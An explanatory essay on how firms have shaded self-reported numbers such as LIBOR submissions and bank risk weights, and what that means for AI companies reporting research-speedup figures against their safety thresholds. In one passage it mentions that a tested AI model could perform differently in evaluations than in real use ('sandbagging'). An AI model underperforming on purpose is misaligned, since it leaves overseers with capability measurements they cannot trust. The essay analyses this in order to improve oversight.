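# How firms have shaped self-reported regulatory numbers, and the lessons for reporting AI research speedup

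## What an AI research speedup figure measures and what depends on it

An AI research speedup figure is an estimate of how many times faster AI research, or AI progress as a whole, goes because researchers use AI. Some AI companies now make such estimates about themselves, and some have promised safety measures once the figure reaches a set value. Regulators in other fields have long relied on numbers that firms produce about themselves. Banks submitted the interest rates behind the LIBOR benchmark, and many still calculate the risk weights that determine how much capital they must hold. Drug companies report their own clinical trials, and Volkswagen had to show that its diesel cars met emissions limits. In each of these fields, some firms shaped the numbers in their own favour. How easily an AI company could do the same depends on what its speedup figure measures and what the company stands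 to lose when the figure rises.

### Two meanings of speedup

AI research here means making better AI models. A researcher proposes a change to a model's design, its training data or the way it learns, writes code to test it, runs the experiment on specialised chips and reads the results. Ideas that work in small experiments go into the next large training run. AI systems can take over parts of this work. They write and debug code, launch and monitor experiments, sort through the results and suggest what to try next. Some companies want them to take over far more. OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, from September 2026, lists an automated AI researcher among the company's main goals.

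"Speedup" can mean two quantities. Researcher uplift is how many times faster individual staff work with AI than without it. The progress multiple is the rate at which AI capabilities improve, divided by an earlier baseline rate. Uplift is usually much larger. A report of "a 3x speedup" without specifying which quantity is meant is nearly useless to anyone who has to apply a threshold, meaning a value at which a duty, a cost or a review begins.

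A footnote in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risk, gives an example of doubling the rate of AI progress. Suppose that in a normal year a company trains with three times as much compute (computing power) as the year before, and better algorithms make each unit of compute go three times as far. The gains multiply, for a 9-fold "effective scaleup". Doubling the rate of progress fits two such years into one, so the result is 9 × 9 = 81-fold, not 18-fold. Anthropic adds that doubling researchers' productivity does not necessarily double the rate of progress.

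With the same numbers, doubling overall progress requires tripling algorithmic progress. AI that speeds up researchers does not by itself bring more chips, so this calculation assumes compute still grows 3-fold a year. Algorithms must then supply the remaining 27-fold of the 81-fold gain (81 ÷ 3), which is three normal years of algorithmic gains in one (3 × 3 × 3). This does not yet account for how much faster the staff must work to achieve those gains.

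In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) extends the reasoning to the individual researcher. Cotra works at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, but took no part in its study of Anthropic. She starts by estimating that algorithmic progress must be perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast for overall progress to double. The figure is 3 if algorithms supply half of normal growth, as in Anthropic's example, and 2.5 if they supply two-thirds. She widens the range to 2 to 3 times because both the size of the speedup and AI's share of it are uncertain.

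Next comes the labour. Researchers need chips as well as time, because they have to test their ideas. Cotra uses a simple Cobb-Douglas model, a standard formula in economics for output that depends on more than one input, and gives labour and experiment compute equal weight:

rate of algorithmic progress ∝ (labour)^½ × (experiment compute)^½

If experiment compute stays the same, an algorithmic speedup of 2 times needs a labour uplift of about 4 times, and a speedup of 3 times needs an uplift of about 9 times.

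That would be enough at the start. But faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. In the past, growth in staff and compute made up for ideas getting harder to find. Staff numbers still grow at roughly the old rate, so AI's contribution has to keep rising to hold the new pace. Cotra estimates that after several months of this, the uplift needed today is perhaps 10x, which she compares to a bubble where each researcher lives through ten days for every day that passes outside.

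Cotra calls the estimate very uncertain, and it depends heavily on the weight given to labour. Tripling algorithmic progress takes an uplift of about 4.8 if that weight is 0.7 instead of 0.5, and about 39 if it is 0.3. Anthropic staff informally report an uplift of about 12x, which Cotra finds surprisingly close to her own figure, but people's impressions of their own speed are weak evidence. They may be thinking of the part of the job where AI helps most. If someone spends half the week coding and the other half of their work can't be sped up, faster coding can at most double their total output. Thomas Kwa, also at METR, has used a similar bottleneck to argue that a large rise in the amount of code Anthropic writes need not mean an equal rise in research, though others at METR disagree. The gap between uplift and progress is better supported than the figure of ten. Even if experiments needed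 no chips, doubling progress in Anthropic's example would take a 3x uplift.

### The thresholds in force

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) reports that twelve companies had published safety policies for their most advanced models by December 2025, and that nine of the policies contained capability thresholds. Some of these thresholds concern AI that speeds up AI research.

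Davidson (2025) gives the clearest reasoning for using a speedup multiple as a warning sign. In *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress*, a research note from March 2025, he argues that AI able to triple the pace of a company's software progress should count as very dangerous. That pace would probably require AI that could automate more than three-quarters of research tasks, and even faster progress could soon follow. He therefore treats a doubling as the warning sign, at which a company should pause unless it has strong protections in place. To avoid reacting to a lucky run, he would look for three years' worth of progress, at the 2020–23 pace, within 18 months.

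Davidson's multiples exclude gains from more training compute. Anthropic includes those gains because its test concerns the overall growth of AI capabilities. Its threshold is a doubling of overall progress, which corresponds to a tripling of software progress on the illustrative numbers in its footnote. On those numbers, the threshold equals Davidson's danger level and is above his warning sign.

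Anthropic revised the test in April and July 2026. Under the wording in force since July 8, the test is met if Anthropic's models could "fully substitute" for all of its research scientists and research engineers at a cost within a factor of five, or if there is "dramatic acceleration". For the latter, Anthropic must "observe or expect" progress at twice the rate it would otherwise expect and twice the fastest rate it saw over at least three model generations before AI contributed much. It must also be plausible that the automation of research, rather than extra staff or chips, accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, so that the trend seems likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

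OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels for what the company calls AI self-improvement. A model reaches "High" when its effect equals giving every OpenAI researcher "a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant", relative to 2024. This level describes researcher uplift but doesn't specify a multiple. "Critical" means fully automated AI research, and OpenAI gives two signs of it: a superhuman research-scientist agent, and a generational improvement in "1/5th the wall-clock time of equivalent progress in 2024", kept up for several months. OpenAI's example of such an improvement is the step from its o1 model to o3, sped up to four weeks, which implies about 20 weeks at the 2024 pace.

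That amounts to a progress multiple of about five, which is much further from two than it looks. In Anthropic's example, five normal years of progress in one would be a 59,000-fold scaleup (9 to the fifth power), compared with 81-fold for a doubling. OpenAI's definition also doesn't specify a metric for a "generational" improvement or a number of months for "several".

These definitions may soon change. On August 18, 2026, OpenAI said it was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). An unreleased OpenAI model had breached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and another model, Astra, seemed close to the Critical level for cybersecurity. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still used the existing framework to rate Astra Critical for cybersecurity, the company's first model at that level. OpenAI's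 *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 18, describes the company's practices from training to release, but no new edition of the framework seems to have appeared by early December, so the April 2025 wording still applies.

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which covers Google DeepMind's models, uses the word "substantially" where the other policies specify a twofold or fivefold acceleration. A model reaches the acceleration level when its use has led to "AI progress substantially accelerating from historical rates", and Google decides what counts as substantial. A model reaches the higher automation level when it can do all the work of any Google team that focuses on improving AI, at roughly comparable cost.

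| Company and level | Quantity | What follows | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, automated R&D | Progress multiple of 2, or full replacement of research staff | Outside review of any heavily redacted risk report; a duty to delay development in two situations | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer, who inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust |
| OpenAI, High | Researcher uplift, no multiple | Stronger security controls | Company leadership, on the advice of an internal Safety Advisory Group; a board committee oversees |
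| OpenAI, Critical | Progress multiple of about 5, or a superhuman research agent | A halt to further development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards | As for High |
| Google, acceleration | Progress, no multiple | Security level 3; a safety case (a reasoned argument that risk is acceptable) before release or high-risk internal use | An internal "governance function" that Google does not name |
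| Google, automation | Full automation of a research team | Security level 4, which Google recommends for the whole field; a safety case as above | As for acceleration |

Several of these duties have limits. Anthropic commits to delaying if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model, or strong evidence that every such competitor can show its risks are contained and Anthropic has yet to match them. Neither commitment applies if a competitor close behind cannot show that its risks are contained, though Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too. OpenAI may lower the safeguards it requires if a rival releases a comparable system without comparable protection. Google needs a safety case to use a model but can keep developing the model without one.

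At all three companies, insiders decide whether the model has reached the threshold. Anthropic comes closest to having an outside check, because its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which appoints some of the company's directors, can demand an external review.

### Why a firm may want a figure below the line

Crossing a threshold is expensive and slows a company down. OpenAI would have to stop developing its best model. Anthropic would have to show outside reviewers a nearly unredacted version of a report that it had heavily redacted for the public. Google concedes that its highest security level may have "substantial innovation costs". Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, put the compute overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20%. OpenAI introduced that monitoring because of other risks, but a company that crossed a self-improvement threshold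 could expect the same kind of expense.

Delay hurts most when rivals keep going. Anthropic no longer promises to hold its models' risk to an acceptable level regardless of what others do. Its stated reason is that if one developer pauses while the rest move ahead, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace. A manager who sincerely believes this has a reason besides profit to prefer a speedup figure of 1.9 to one of 2.1.

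A company trying to build an automated researcher also has a reason to report a high speedup, because it will want investors and recruits to see its progress. Companies do sometimes say they are at or near a threshold, as OpenAI did with Astra's cybersecurity rating. Cotra reports that Anthropic wrote in its S-1, the filing that precedes a public share offering in the United States, that it "may imminently meet" its own acceleration threshold. Companies therefore won't necessarily push every figure down. Because speedup has two meanings, a company could even impress recruits with a 12x uplift and reassure a safety reviewer with a progress multiple below 2, and both figures could be accurate.

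### How a figure can move without an obvious lie

Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. This can happen to a speedup figure in at least four ways without anyone inventing data.

Judgement is the most direct source of bias, because it enters wherever the reporter has to estimate something that can't be measured. Anthropic's test requires many such estimates, including the rate of progress it would "expect" without AI and the share of a doubling that it credits to automation. Informed people can disagree about these in good faith. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), reviewers with access to confidential data agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models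 had already crossed the threshold.

A figure can also change with the choice of statistical model, the formula that turns raw data into an estimate. To estimate a progress multiple, an analyst must choose which benchmarks to use, which AI systems to include, and where the old trend ends and the new one begins. A full set of these choices is called a specification. METR estimated a multiple of about 2 in its study of Anthropic. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, points out that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and drops to 1.4 when other companies' AI systems are included. Anyone free to choose which specification to report can therefore get a figure above or below a threshold of 2.

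Choosing the measure after seeing the results changes the quantity being reported. Suppose a company tracks benchmark scores, training efficiency, the time between releases and staff output. Three of the four have doubled their pace and the fourth is 1.6 times as fast, so the company presents the fourth as its measure of progress. The figure is accurate, but the company chose it because it was the lowest. The remedy is pre-specification, which means fixing the measure and the analysis in writing before anyone knows the results.

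The last route is behaviour specific to the test, where the figure describes the test correctly but the test does not resemble ordinary work. For example, a company might estimate uplift in a two-week trial in which staff use only its public model, although they use a stronger internal one for the rest of the year. The AI model being tested can also cause the mismatch without the company's help, by performing differently in an evaluation than it would under real conditions. OpenAI lists this behaviour, called "sandbagging", among the capabilities it studies.

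Shading here means moving a reported number in the direction the reporter prefers, either by making a false entry or by choosing among defensible methods. For example, a company is shading if it gets a speedup of 2.1 with one reasonable baseline and 1.8 with another, and reports 1.8 because a figure of 2 would trigger a review.

An honest error is a wrong report that the reporter's interests did not cause. For example, an analyst might accidentally leave a month of test results out of a spreadsheet and so report 1.8 instead of 2.1. The analyst would have made the same mistake even if a low figure had been bad for the company.

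In lawful optimisation, a company changes the facts and then reports them correctly. Suppose a rule bases the speedup figure on the models a company has released by December 31. The company holds back its strongest model until January and reports 1.8 for the year. The report is true and the rule permits the delay, so any fault lies in the rule. All three companies have reported 1.8, and a regulator who receives only the number cannot tell them apart.

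## Is the number a judgement? The case of LIBOR

A firm can most easily shade a number when it is an estimate that nobody can check against a recorded fact. LIBOR, the London Interbank Offered Rate, was an average of such estimates. It represented the interest rate at which large banks could borrow from one another without collateral, and lenders around the world used it to set interest on contracts. A company might pay "LIBOR plus 2%" on a loan, so its payments rose and fell with LIBOR. The Wheatley Review, an official British inquiry, put the value of contracts that used LIBOR in 2012 at well over $300 trillion.

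### What the banks had to estimate

The British Bankers' Association (BBA), a trade body, ran LIBOR. Every business day, a panel of banks for each currency submitted rates for 15 loan lengths, from overnight to a year. The US dollar panel had 16 banks. As the UK Supreme Court's *R (Respondent) v Hayes (Appellant); R (Respondent) v Palombo (Appellant)* (2025) explains, each bank had to give the rate at which it "could borrow funds" by asking for and accepting offers from other banks "in reasonable market size" just before 11 a.m. in London.

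The question was hypothetical because on most mornings a bank had not just borrowed dollars for, say, exactly six months, so its submitter (the employee who chose the figure) had no price to copy. The submitter worked from the bank's recent loans, prices in related markets and information from brokers. Even a bank with real offers might have had several to choose from. Larger loans often cost more than smaller ones, and the BBA had deliberately left "reasonable market size" undefined, as the Second Circuit, a US appeals court, noted in *USA v. Connolly* (2022). Two submitters at the same bank could therefore have given different answers in good faith. Submitters had even less evidence to work from starting in late 2007, when the financial crisis nearly stopped lending between banks for longer than overnight.

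### How one bank could move the average

Thomson Reuters, a data company, ranked the submissions, dropped the highest and lowest quarters, and averaged the rest. This trimmed mean seems to protect well against a false entry. Suppose 16 banks submit rates from 3.00% to 3.15% in steps of 0.01 percentage points. The bank at 3.11% decides it would profit from a lower LIBOR and submits 2.90% instead.

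| | Lowest four (dropped) | Middle eight (averaged) | Highest four (dropped) | LIBOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All banks honest | 3.00 to 3.03 | 3.04 to 3.11 | 3.12 to 3.15 | 3.075% |
| One bank moves from 3.11 to 2.90 | 2.90, 3.00 to 3.02 | 3.03 to 3.10 | 3.12 to 3.15 | 3.065% |

The calculation discards the false entry, but LIBOR still falls by 0.01 percentage points, or one basis point, because the honest 3.03% entry, which would otherwise have been discarded, takes the bank's place in the middle group. If the bank has a $50 billion position whose payout depends on three-month LIBOR, one basis point is worth $1.25 million ($50 billion × 0.0001 × ¼ of a year).

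A submission of 3.03% would have had the same effect as 2.90% and looked much less odd. Trimming limits how far one bank can move LIBOR, but the bank can get the full effect with a small, believable change. A second bank can double the effect. If the bank at 3.10% also drops to 2.90%, LIBOR falls to 3.055%. If all 16 banks shade their figures by the same amount, LIBOR moves by that full amount despite the trimming.

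Traders understood this. In March 2006 a trader at Barclays asked for a very low three-month dollar submission, preferably low enough to get the bank "kicked out" of the average. The trader's desk had about $80 billion tied to that day's rate, so by the same arithmetic each basis point was worth about $2 million.

### Trading profits and the fear of looking weak

That request comes from evidence that the authorities published in June 2012, when Barclays settled with the US Department of Justice, the US Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Financial Services Authority (FSA), then Britain's financial regulator. The evidence shows two separate motives.

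One motive was trading profit. Barclays' traders held contracts whose payouts depended on LIBOR, so they wanted it higher on some days and lower on others. The FSA's *Final Notice* (2012) records at least 173 requests to the bank's submitters for particular dollar rates between January 2005 and May 2009. The traders discussed these requests openly at their desks, and one set calendar reminders to make them.

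The FSA compared 111 of the dollar requests with what Barclays then submitted. About 70% of the submissions fitted the request, 14% did not, and the rest were unclear. Some would have fitted by chance, since rates move up and down, but the submitters' replies are harder to attribute to chance. One submitter told a trader, "I am going 90 altho 91 is what I should be posting", meaning that he would submit 4.90% instead of 4.91%.

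The other motive was reputation. The BBA published every bank's submissions under its name each day, and a high rate suggested that other banks thought that bank might fail. In September 2007 a Bloomberg columnist pointed out that Barclays had the highest three-month rates in sterling, euros and dollars, and asked what was going wrong at the bank. Managers then told the submitters to keep their rates closer to those of other banks. On November 29, Barclays saw one-month dollars on offer at 5.60%, and its submitter planned to submit 5.50%. That would have been 20 basis points above the next bank's rate, so his superiors overruled him on a conference call and Barclays submitted 5.30%.

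Some staff objected. Wall Street On Parade's *Need a Little Help Rigging the Market* quotes an email in which a submitter complained that he had to bring his rates artificially into line and so "will not be posting honest prices". Barclays even lowered a figure that it gave to its regulator, the FSA. When the FSA asked in March 2008 what the bank was paying for one-year funding, the submitter planned to answer LIBOR plus 20 basis points. After a discussion with a manager, Barclays told the FSA it was paying LIBOR with nothing added.

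Even so, Barclays's three-month dollar submissions were among the four highest, or tied with one of them, 89% of the time between September 2007 and December 2008. Its staff believed that other banks were understating their borrowing costs by more than Barclays was. If they were right, an honest bank would have looked like the weakest on the panel, and each bank's low figure put pressure on the others to submit low figures too.

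The authorities differed slightly on who was responsible. The CFTC (2012) found that Barclays made false reports "at the direction of members of senior management" to protect its reputation. The FSA found that senior managers' worries led less senior managers to give the instructions, but said the origin of those instructions was unclear. Barclays paid £59.5 million to the FSA and $200 million to the CFTC. It also admitted misconduct and paid another $160 million, according to the Department of Justice's *Barclays Bank PLC Admits Misconduct Related to Submissions* (2012).

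### What outsiders could see in the data

Outsiders were suspicious of the low submissions years before those settlements. In the spring of 2008 the *Wall Street Journal* compared banks' submissions with the price of credit default swaps, which insure a lender against a borrower's default. If a bank's borrowing cost depended only on its risk of default, it should have been close to the risk-free interest rate plus the price of that insurance. Several banks had submitted rates well below that level. The newspaper cautioned that its analysis "doesn't prove that banks are lying or manipulating Libor" (quoted in Abrantes-Metz, Kraten and colleagues, 2012, *Libor manipulation*).

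Abrantes-Metz and her co-authors had circulated a first version of their paper by August 2008. They compared LIBOR with other short-term borrowing rates and examined the individual banks' submissions. They found suspicious patterns, but these alone could not establish that anyone had moved the published rate, because default insurance and interbank loans had both become hard to trade during the crisis, and prices that normally moved together had diverged in many markets.

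Such comparisons were also too coarse to detect the traders' requests, which typically moved a submission by a basis point or two. Connan Snider and Thomas Youle found a finer test in 2010, and *Essays on Libor Manipulation* (Youle, 2014) develops it. It relies on the fact that, because LIBOR is a trimmed mean, a bank that wants a lower LIBOR gains nothing by submitting a rate below the fourth-lowest submission of the other 15 banks (3.03% in the example above). The submissions of such banks should therefore pile up around that point, a pattern known as bunching.

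Honest submissions might also cluster there, so Youle fitted a statistical model of how the banks' rates normally moved together. Many more of the three-month dollar submissions sat near the fourth-lowest than the model predicted. The fear of looking weak does not easily explain this, because investors had no reason to care whether a bank ranked fourth or fifth from the bottom.

The test could indicate that trading motives were widespread, but it could not identify a false submission or the person who had asked for it. The researchers also could not see the banks' positions. The abstract of the original paper, reprinted in *LIBOR Economics* (2012), calls the evidence that banks stood to profit only "suggestive". The emails linked the submissions to the banks' potential profit, and only investigators with the power to demand documents could get them.

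*Motives and Consequences of Libor Strategic Reporting* (Bonaldi, 2023) models the banks' incentives and uses their submissions alone to infer what LIBOR would have been if every bank had answered truthfully. By this estimate, the published rate was on average at least 25 basis points too low in the period after Lehman Brothers failed in September 2008, mostly because the banks wanted to look creditworthy. The estimate assumes that every bank on the panel had the same average borrowing cost. Without that assumption, the model still points to reputation as the main motive, but it can't be used to work out what a truthful LIBOR would have been.

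Bonaldi found no evidence of manipulation before September 2007, but Barclays' traders had been sending requests since at least January 2005. Both can be true because the traders wanted small changes in both directions, which would largely cancel out in an average over months. So a lack of visible bias in a series of reports is weak evidence that each report was honest.

### Why a false estimate was hard to prove

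Prosecutors struggled even when they had emails. A New York jury convicted Matthew Connolly and Gavin Black, who worked at Deutsche Bank, of fraud in 2018. In one exchange from November 2005, Connolly asked for a higher one-month dollar rate because traders he supervised were due to receive payments based on about $15 billion. The submitter had planned to submit 4.29% but submitted 4.295%. The seven other banks in the middle group all submitted 4.29%, so LIBOR came out at 4.29063% instead of 4.29%. On $15 billion for one month, that difference is worth about $7,800.

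The Second Circuit reversed the convictions in January 2022. The BBA had asked what rate a bank "could" borrow at, so the court reasoned that a submission was true if the bank could have borrowed at that rate, whatever its motive. The prosecution therefore had to show that Deutsche Bank could not have borrowed at the rates it submitted, and none of its witnesses said so. Three of them had taken part in the practice and testified that they had known it was wrong. The judges accepted that it may have been unfair, but held that this did not make the submissions false.

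Prosecutors had argued that Deutsche Bank had one true rate each day, produced by a spreadsheet that staff called the "pricer", so any change at a trader's request made the number false. But the main submitter testified that he adjusted the spreadsheet by hand even on days without a request. He also spoke to five brokers a day, and sometimes submitted the pricer's rate, sometimes the brokers' and sometimes one in between. The court could find no fixed method that the traders had made him depart from. The BBA's rules did not help the prosecution either. They required banks to choose their rates without reference to other banks' submissions, but until 2013 they did not forbid submitters to consider their own bank's trades.

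English law applies a different test, as the UK Supreme Court explained in July 2025. A submitter is stating an opinion about the rate, and the statement is false if the submitter does not hold that opinion. Lord Leggatt, who wrote the judgment, pointed out that the American test could never identify an inflated rate as false, because a bank can always find someone willing to lend to it at too high an interest rate.

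The English test is also difficult to apply, because prosecutors must prove what someone believed. Tom Hayes, a yen trader at UBS and then Citigroup, admitted asking for rates that suited his trades. His defence was that several rates were valid on any given morning and that he only asked submitters to choose one within that range that helped his trades. The trial judge told the jury that a submission could not be genuine if it took any account of commercial advantage. The UK Supreme Court held that this took the central question away from the jury. It quashed the convictions of Hayes and of Carlo Palombo, a Barclays trader convicted over LIBOR's euro counterpart, EURIBOR, though it found "ample evidence" on which a properly instructed jury could have convicted each of them.

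The 2006 Barclays email shows how much the two tests differ. A submitter who writes that he should be posting 91, and then posts 90, has admitted that 90 is not his real opinion, which would be powerful evidence in London. In New York, prosecutors would still have to show that Barclays could not have borrowed at 4.90%. One Barclays submitter told the FSA that he thought the bank could have raised money at the rates he had adjusted. Britain's Serious Fraud Office prosecuted 20 people over LIBOR and EURIBOR. Nine were convicted or pleaded guilty and 11 were acquitted, and the 2025 judgment then overturned two of the convictions.

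### From estimates to transactions

The first reforms kept the banks' estimates and tightened the rules around them. Submitting to LIBOR had not been a regulated activity, and an internal audit at the FSA later gave this as one reason the regulator had handled the warning signs too narrowly. After the Wheatley Review of 2012, Britain brought LIBOR under regulation, and Parliament made it a crime to knowingly or recklessly make a false or misleading statement for the purpose of setting a benchmark. A 2013 code of conduct barred traders from trying to influence submitters. In 2014 a subsidiary of Intercontinental Exchange, which runs financial exchanges, took over LIBOR from the BBA.

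One change addressed banks' fear of looking weak. Since April 2013, the public has been able to see each bank's submissions only after three months, when a high figure is little guide to the bank's current health. Youle had warned that complete anonymity would ease banks' worries about their reputation but could backfire by making manipulation by traders harder to detect. A delay avoids much of that problem because outsiders still get the data eventually.

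Enforcement seems to have helped before any of these rules took effect. *Financial Market Misconduct and Public Enforcement* (Gandhi and colleagues, 2019) examined submissions from 2001 to 2012 and found signs of both motives, which were stronger at the banks that regulators later punished. The signs disappeared at all banks after investigations began in 2010. The worst of the financial crisis had also passed by then, so the threat of punishment may be only part of the reason.

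The Wheatley Review recommended that banks support their submissions with real transactions, but too few banks were still lending to each other for that to work well. Regulators eventually gave up on the estimates and moved markets to rates calculated from completed deals. The main replacement for dollar LIBOR is the Secured Overnight Financing Rate, which the Federal Reserve Bank of New York calculates from a very large volume of overnight loans backed by US government debt. The last dollar rates based on bank submissions ended in June 2023.

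Traders can still manipulate a rate based on transactions by making real trades at distorted prices. Barclays' traders had already tried something similar with EURIBOR, by encouraging colleagues to bid for cash at rates that might influence other banks' submissions. But trading at distorted prices costs money, unlike skewing an estimate, and it leaves a record.

### Staff estimates of their own uplift

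The consequences of a LIBOR submission came through markets and reputation. No regulator had set a value of LIBOR at which a bank had to hold more capital, stop trading or undergo a review. The case is therefore good evidence of what can happen to self-reported judgements when money or reputation depends on them, but it provides little evidence of how a firm behaves just below a regulatory threshold.

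The closest counterpart in AI is a researcher's estimate of their own uplift, which Anthropic has collected in staff polls. Researchers have to imagine the same weeks without AI, much as a LIBOR submitter had to imagine a loan. A researcher might honestly think any answer from three to six is reasonable. If a review began at four, they could answer 3.5 without saying anything they believed was false, and nobody could prove the answer wrong.

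Taking the median of many staff estimates, or dropping the extremes, would limit the effect of a few wild guesses. It would not help if most of the staff were biased in the same direction, which is possible when they share an employer, often own stock in it and know how a high figure could hurt the company. A timed comparison of similar tasks done with and without AI would be the closest equivalent to a recorded transaction, though someone at the company would still have to choose the tasks.

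## Does the firm's own model produce it? The case of bank risk weights

A LIBOR submitter chose the rate directly. A bank calculating how much capital it needs feeds its own estimates of risk into a formula that regulators wrote, and supervisors must first approve the models behind those estimates. The bank could still shade the result despite these steps, because it designs the models and knows how each choice affects its capital requirement. Several studies have found that the risk estimates were lowest at the banks with the least capital to spare.

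### From a loan to a capital requirement

Capital is the part of a bank's funding that comes from its shareholders, who absorb losses before depositors do. A bank that funds 100 million of loans with 92 million of deposits and 8 million of capital can lose 8 million before its depositors' money is at risk. Shareholders usually want less capital than regulators do, because the same profit is a higher return on a smaller stake and because governments often rescue failing banks.

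The Basel Committee, a group of central banks and bank supervisors, agrees on international minimum standards for banks, which countries write into law. Its 1988 agreement, Basel I, required capital of at least 8% of risk-weighted assets, the sum of a bank's assets after each is multiplied by a risk weight. Cash had a weight of 0%, home loans 50% and company loans 100%. Since every company loan had the same weight, a bank could earn more interest by lending to riskier companies without needing more capital.

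Basel II, which German banks began to use in 2007, tied the weight to the risk. Under its internal ratings-based (IRB) approach, a bank estimates up to three main quantities for each loan:

- Probability of default (PD) is the chance that the borrower defaults within a year.
- Loss given default (LGD) is the share of the money owed that the bank would lose if that happened.
- Exposure at default (EAD) is the amount the borrower would owe at that point.

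In the "foundation" version the bank estimates only the PD and regulators set the rest. In the "advanced" version it estimates all three. Banks outside the IRB approach use the standardised approach, which has fixed weights. Under it, a loan to a company without a credit rating normally still has a weight of 100%.

A loan of 100 million with a PD of 1% and an LGD of 45% has an expected loss of 0.45 million a year, which the bank should cover from interest and provisions. Capital is for the much larger losses of an exceptionally bad year. The corporate formula, slightly rearranged from the Basel Committee's *An Explanatory Note on the Basel II IRB Risk Weight Functions* (2005), estimates those losses as a share K of the exposure:

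K = LGD × [ N( (G(PD) + √R × G(0.999)) / √(1 − R) ) − PD ] × (1 + (M − 2.5) × b) / (1 − 1.5 × b)

Risk-weighted assets = 12.5 × K × EAD

N is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns a position on the bell curve into a probability, and G is its inverse. In the model behind the formula, a company defaults when the value of its assets falls below some point. G(PD) is that point, which for a PD of 1% is 2.33 standard deviations below average.

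The term with G(0.999) then adds the effect of a year so bad for the whole economy that only one in a thousand would be worse. R is the correlation that determines how strongly such a year affects the borrower. Regulators fixed it between 12% and 24%, with higher values for safer companies, whose troubles are more likely to come from the economy than from their own mistakes. N turns the result back into a probability, the borrower's chance of default in that year. Subtracting the ordinary PD removes the expected loss, which the bank has already covered.

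The last fraction adjusts for M, the loan's maturity in years, because a longer loan has more time to go bad. Its slope b equals (0.11852 − 0.05478 × ln PD)². The 12.5 is 1 divided by 8%, so 8% of risk-weighted assets gives K again.

Suppose the bank's analysts lower their estimate of the probability of default on the 100 million loan from 1% to 0.5%, with a loss given default (LGD) of 45% and a maturity of 2.5 years.

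| | PD of 1% | PD of 0.5% |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation R | 19.3% | 21.3% |
| Chance of default in the terrible year | 14.0% | 9.8% |
| LGD × (that chance − PD) | 5.86% | 4.17% |
| Maturity factor | 1.26 | 1.33 |
| Capital share K | 7.39% | 5.57% |
| Risk weight | 92.3% | 69.6% |
| Capital required | 7.39 million | 5.57 million |

The risk weights match the 92.32% and 69.61% in the Committee's table, reprinted in *Illustrative IRB Risk Weights* (2019). Lowering one estimate by half a percentage point cuts the bank's capital requirement by 1.82 million, or a quarter. The capital that supported a loan of 100 million would then support one of 133 million.

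Nobody can easily show that 0.5% was wrong. If a bank has 200 such borrowers and the true PD is 1%, it should expect two defaults a year. But even if defaults are independent, there is about a 40% chance of one or none, which would be consistent with an estimate of 0.5%. In practice defaults cluster in recessions, so a bank can go years without learning much. The Committee chose the one-in-a-thousand standard partly as a cushion against errors in banks' estimates, but a fixed cushion works less well if the errors tend to go one way.

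### Different estimates for the same borrower

A probability of default (PD) describes the borrower, not the lender. Two banks that lend to the same company should therefore estimate similar PDs, and researchers can look for biased estimates by comparing them.

Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021), in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, did this with Germany's credit register, which covers loans of at least €1.5 million. Only 45 of the 1,603 banks in their data adopted the IRB approach, and they moved to it one portfolio at a time as supervisors approved each model. For several years, an adopting bank estimated PDs for two groups of loans, but only one group's PDs determined its capital. The researchers could therefore compare two banks' estimates for the same company in the same year when the estimate affected capital at only one of them.

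The probabilities of default (PDs) were 22% to 29% lower where they affected capital requirements. For the median loan, with a PD of 0.38%, correcting a gap of that size would raise the capital requirement from 5.19% of the unsecured amount to between 5.85% and 6.09%.

A second check compared predicted defaults with actual ones. Every year from 2008 to 2012, companies in the IRB portfolios defaulted more often than the banks had predicted. The same banks' predicted default rates for their other loans were about right in 2008 and slightly too high afterwards. If an unexpected recession had caused the errors, the banks would have underpredicted defaults in both groups of loans.

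The underestimate was worst for the quarter of IRB loans with the lowest PDs, which averaged 0.06%, while 0.53% of the borrowers actually defaulted. Required capital rises fastest with PD at the low end, so the error reduced it substantially. Banks needed €1.90 of capital for every €100 of unsecured lending, when the actual default rate implied €6.10. Across all the IRB loans, Behn and colleagues estimate that using actual default rates would have raised required capital by €34.7 billion, or 76%, with €24.4 billion of the increase coming from the lowest-PD quarter.

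Two further findings make it harder to believe that the banks misjudged their customers. First, they charged higher interest on the IRB loans, even to the same company in the same year, which suggests that whoever set the rates saw the risk. (The researchers had to infer interest rates from repayments and company accounts, and could do so for only a small part of the sample.) Second, the gap was large at the banks with the lowest capital ratios and reversed at those with ratios above 16.7%.

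The bias came from new loans, however, not from banks cutting the PDs of existing customers when a portfolio switched. PDs for loans granted in the year after the reform underestimated the 2009 default rate by about 0.8 percentage points more than PDs for loans granted in the year before. Banks could not easily change the models without permission, but some of the inputs are judgements, such as how good a company's management is. A loan officer who leaves out a doubt about the management hasn't falsified anything. The paper is explicitly not about outright fraud, and it compares the pattern to Goodhart's law.

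Several banks share each syndicated loan, so their estimates of its risk can be compared. In *Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models*, Plosser and Santos (2014) used the probabilities of default (PDs) that 15 large banks reported to US regulators for 14,870 of these loans between 2010 and 2013. The study compared each bank's PD with the median for the same loan in the same quarter. On average, one bank's PDs were 25% below the median and another's were 69% above it.

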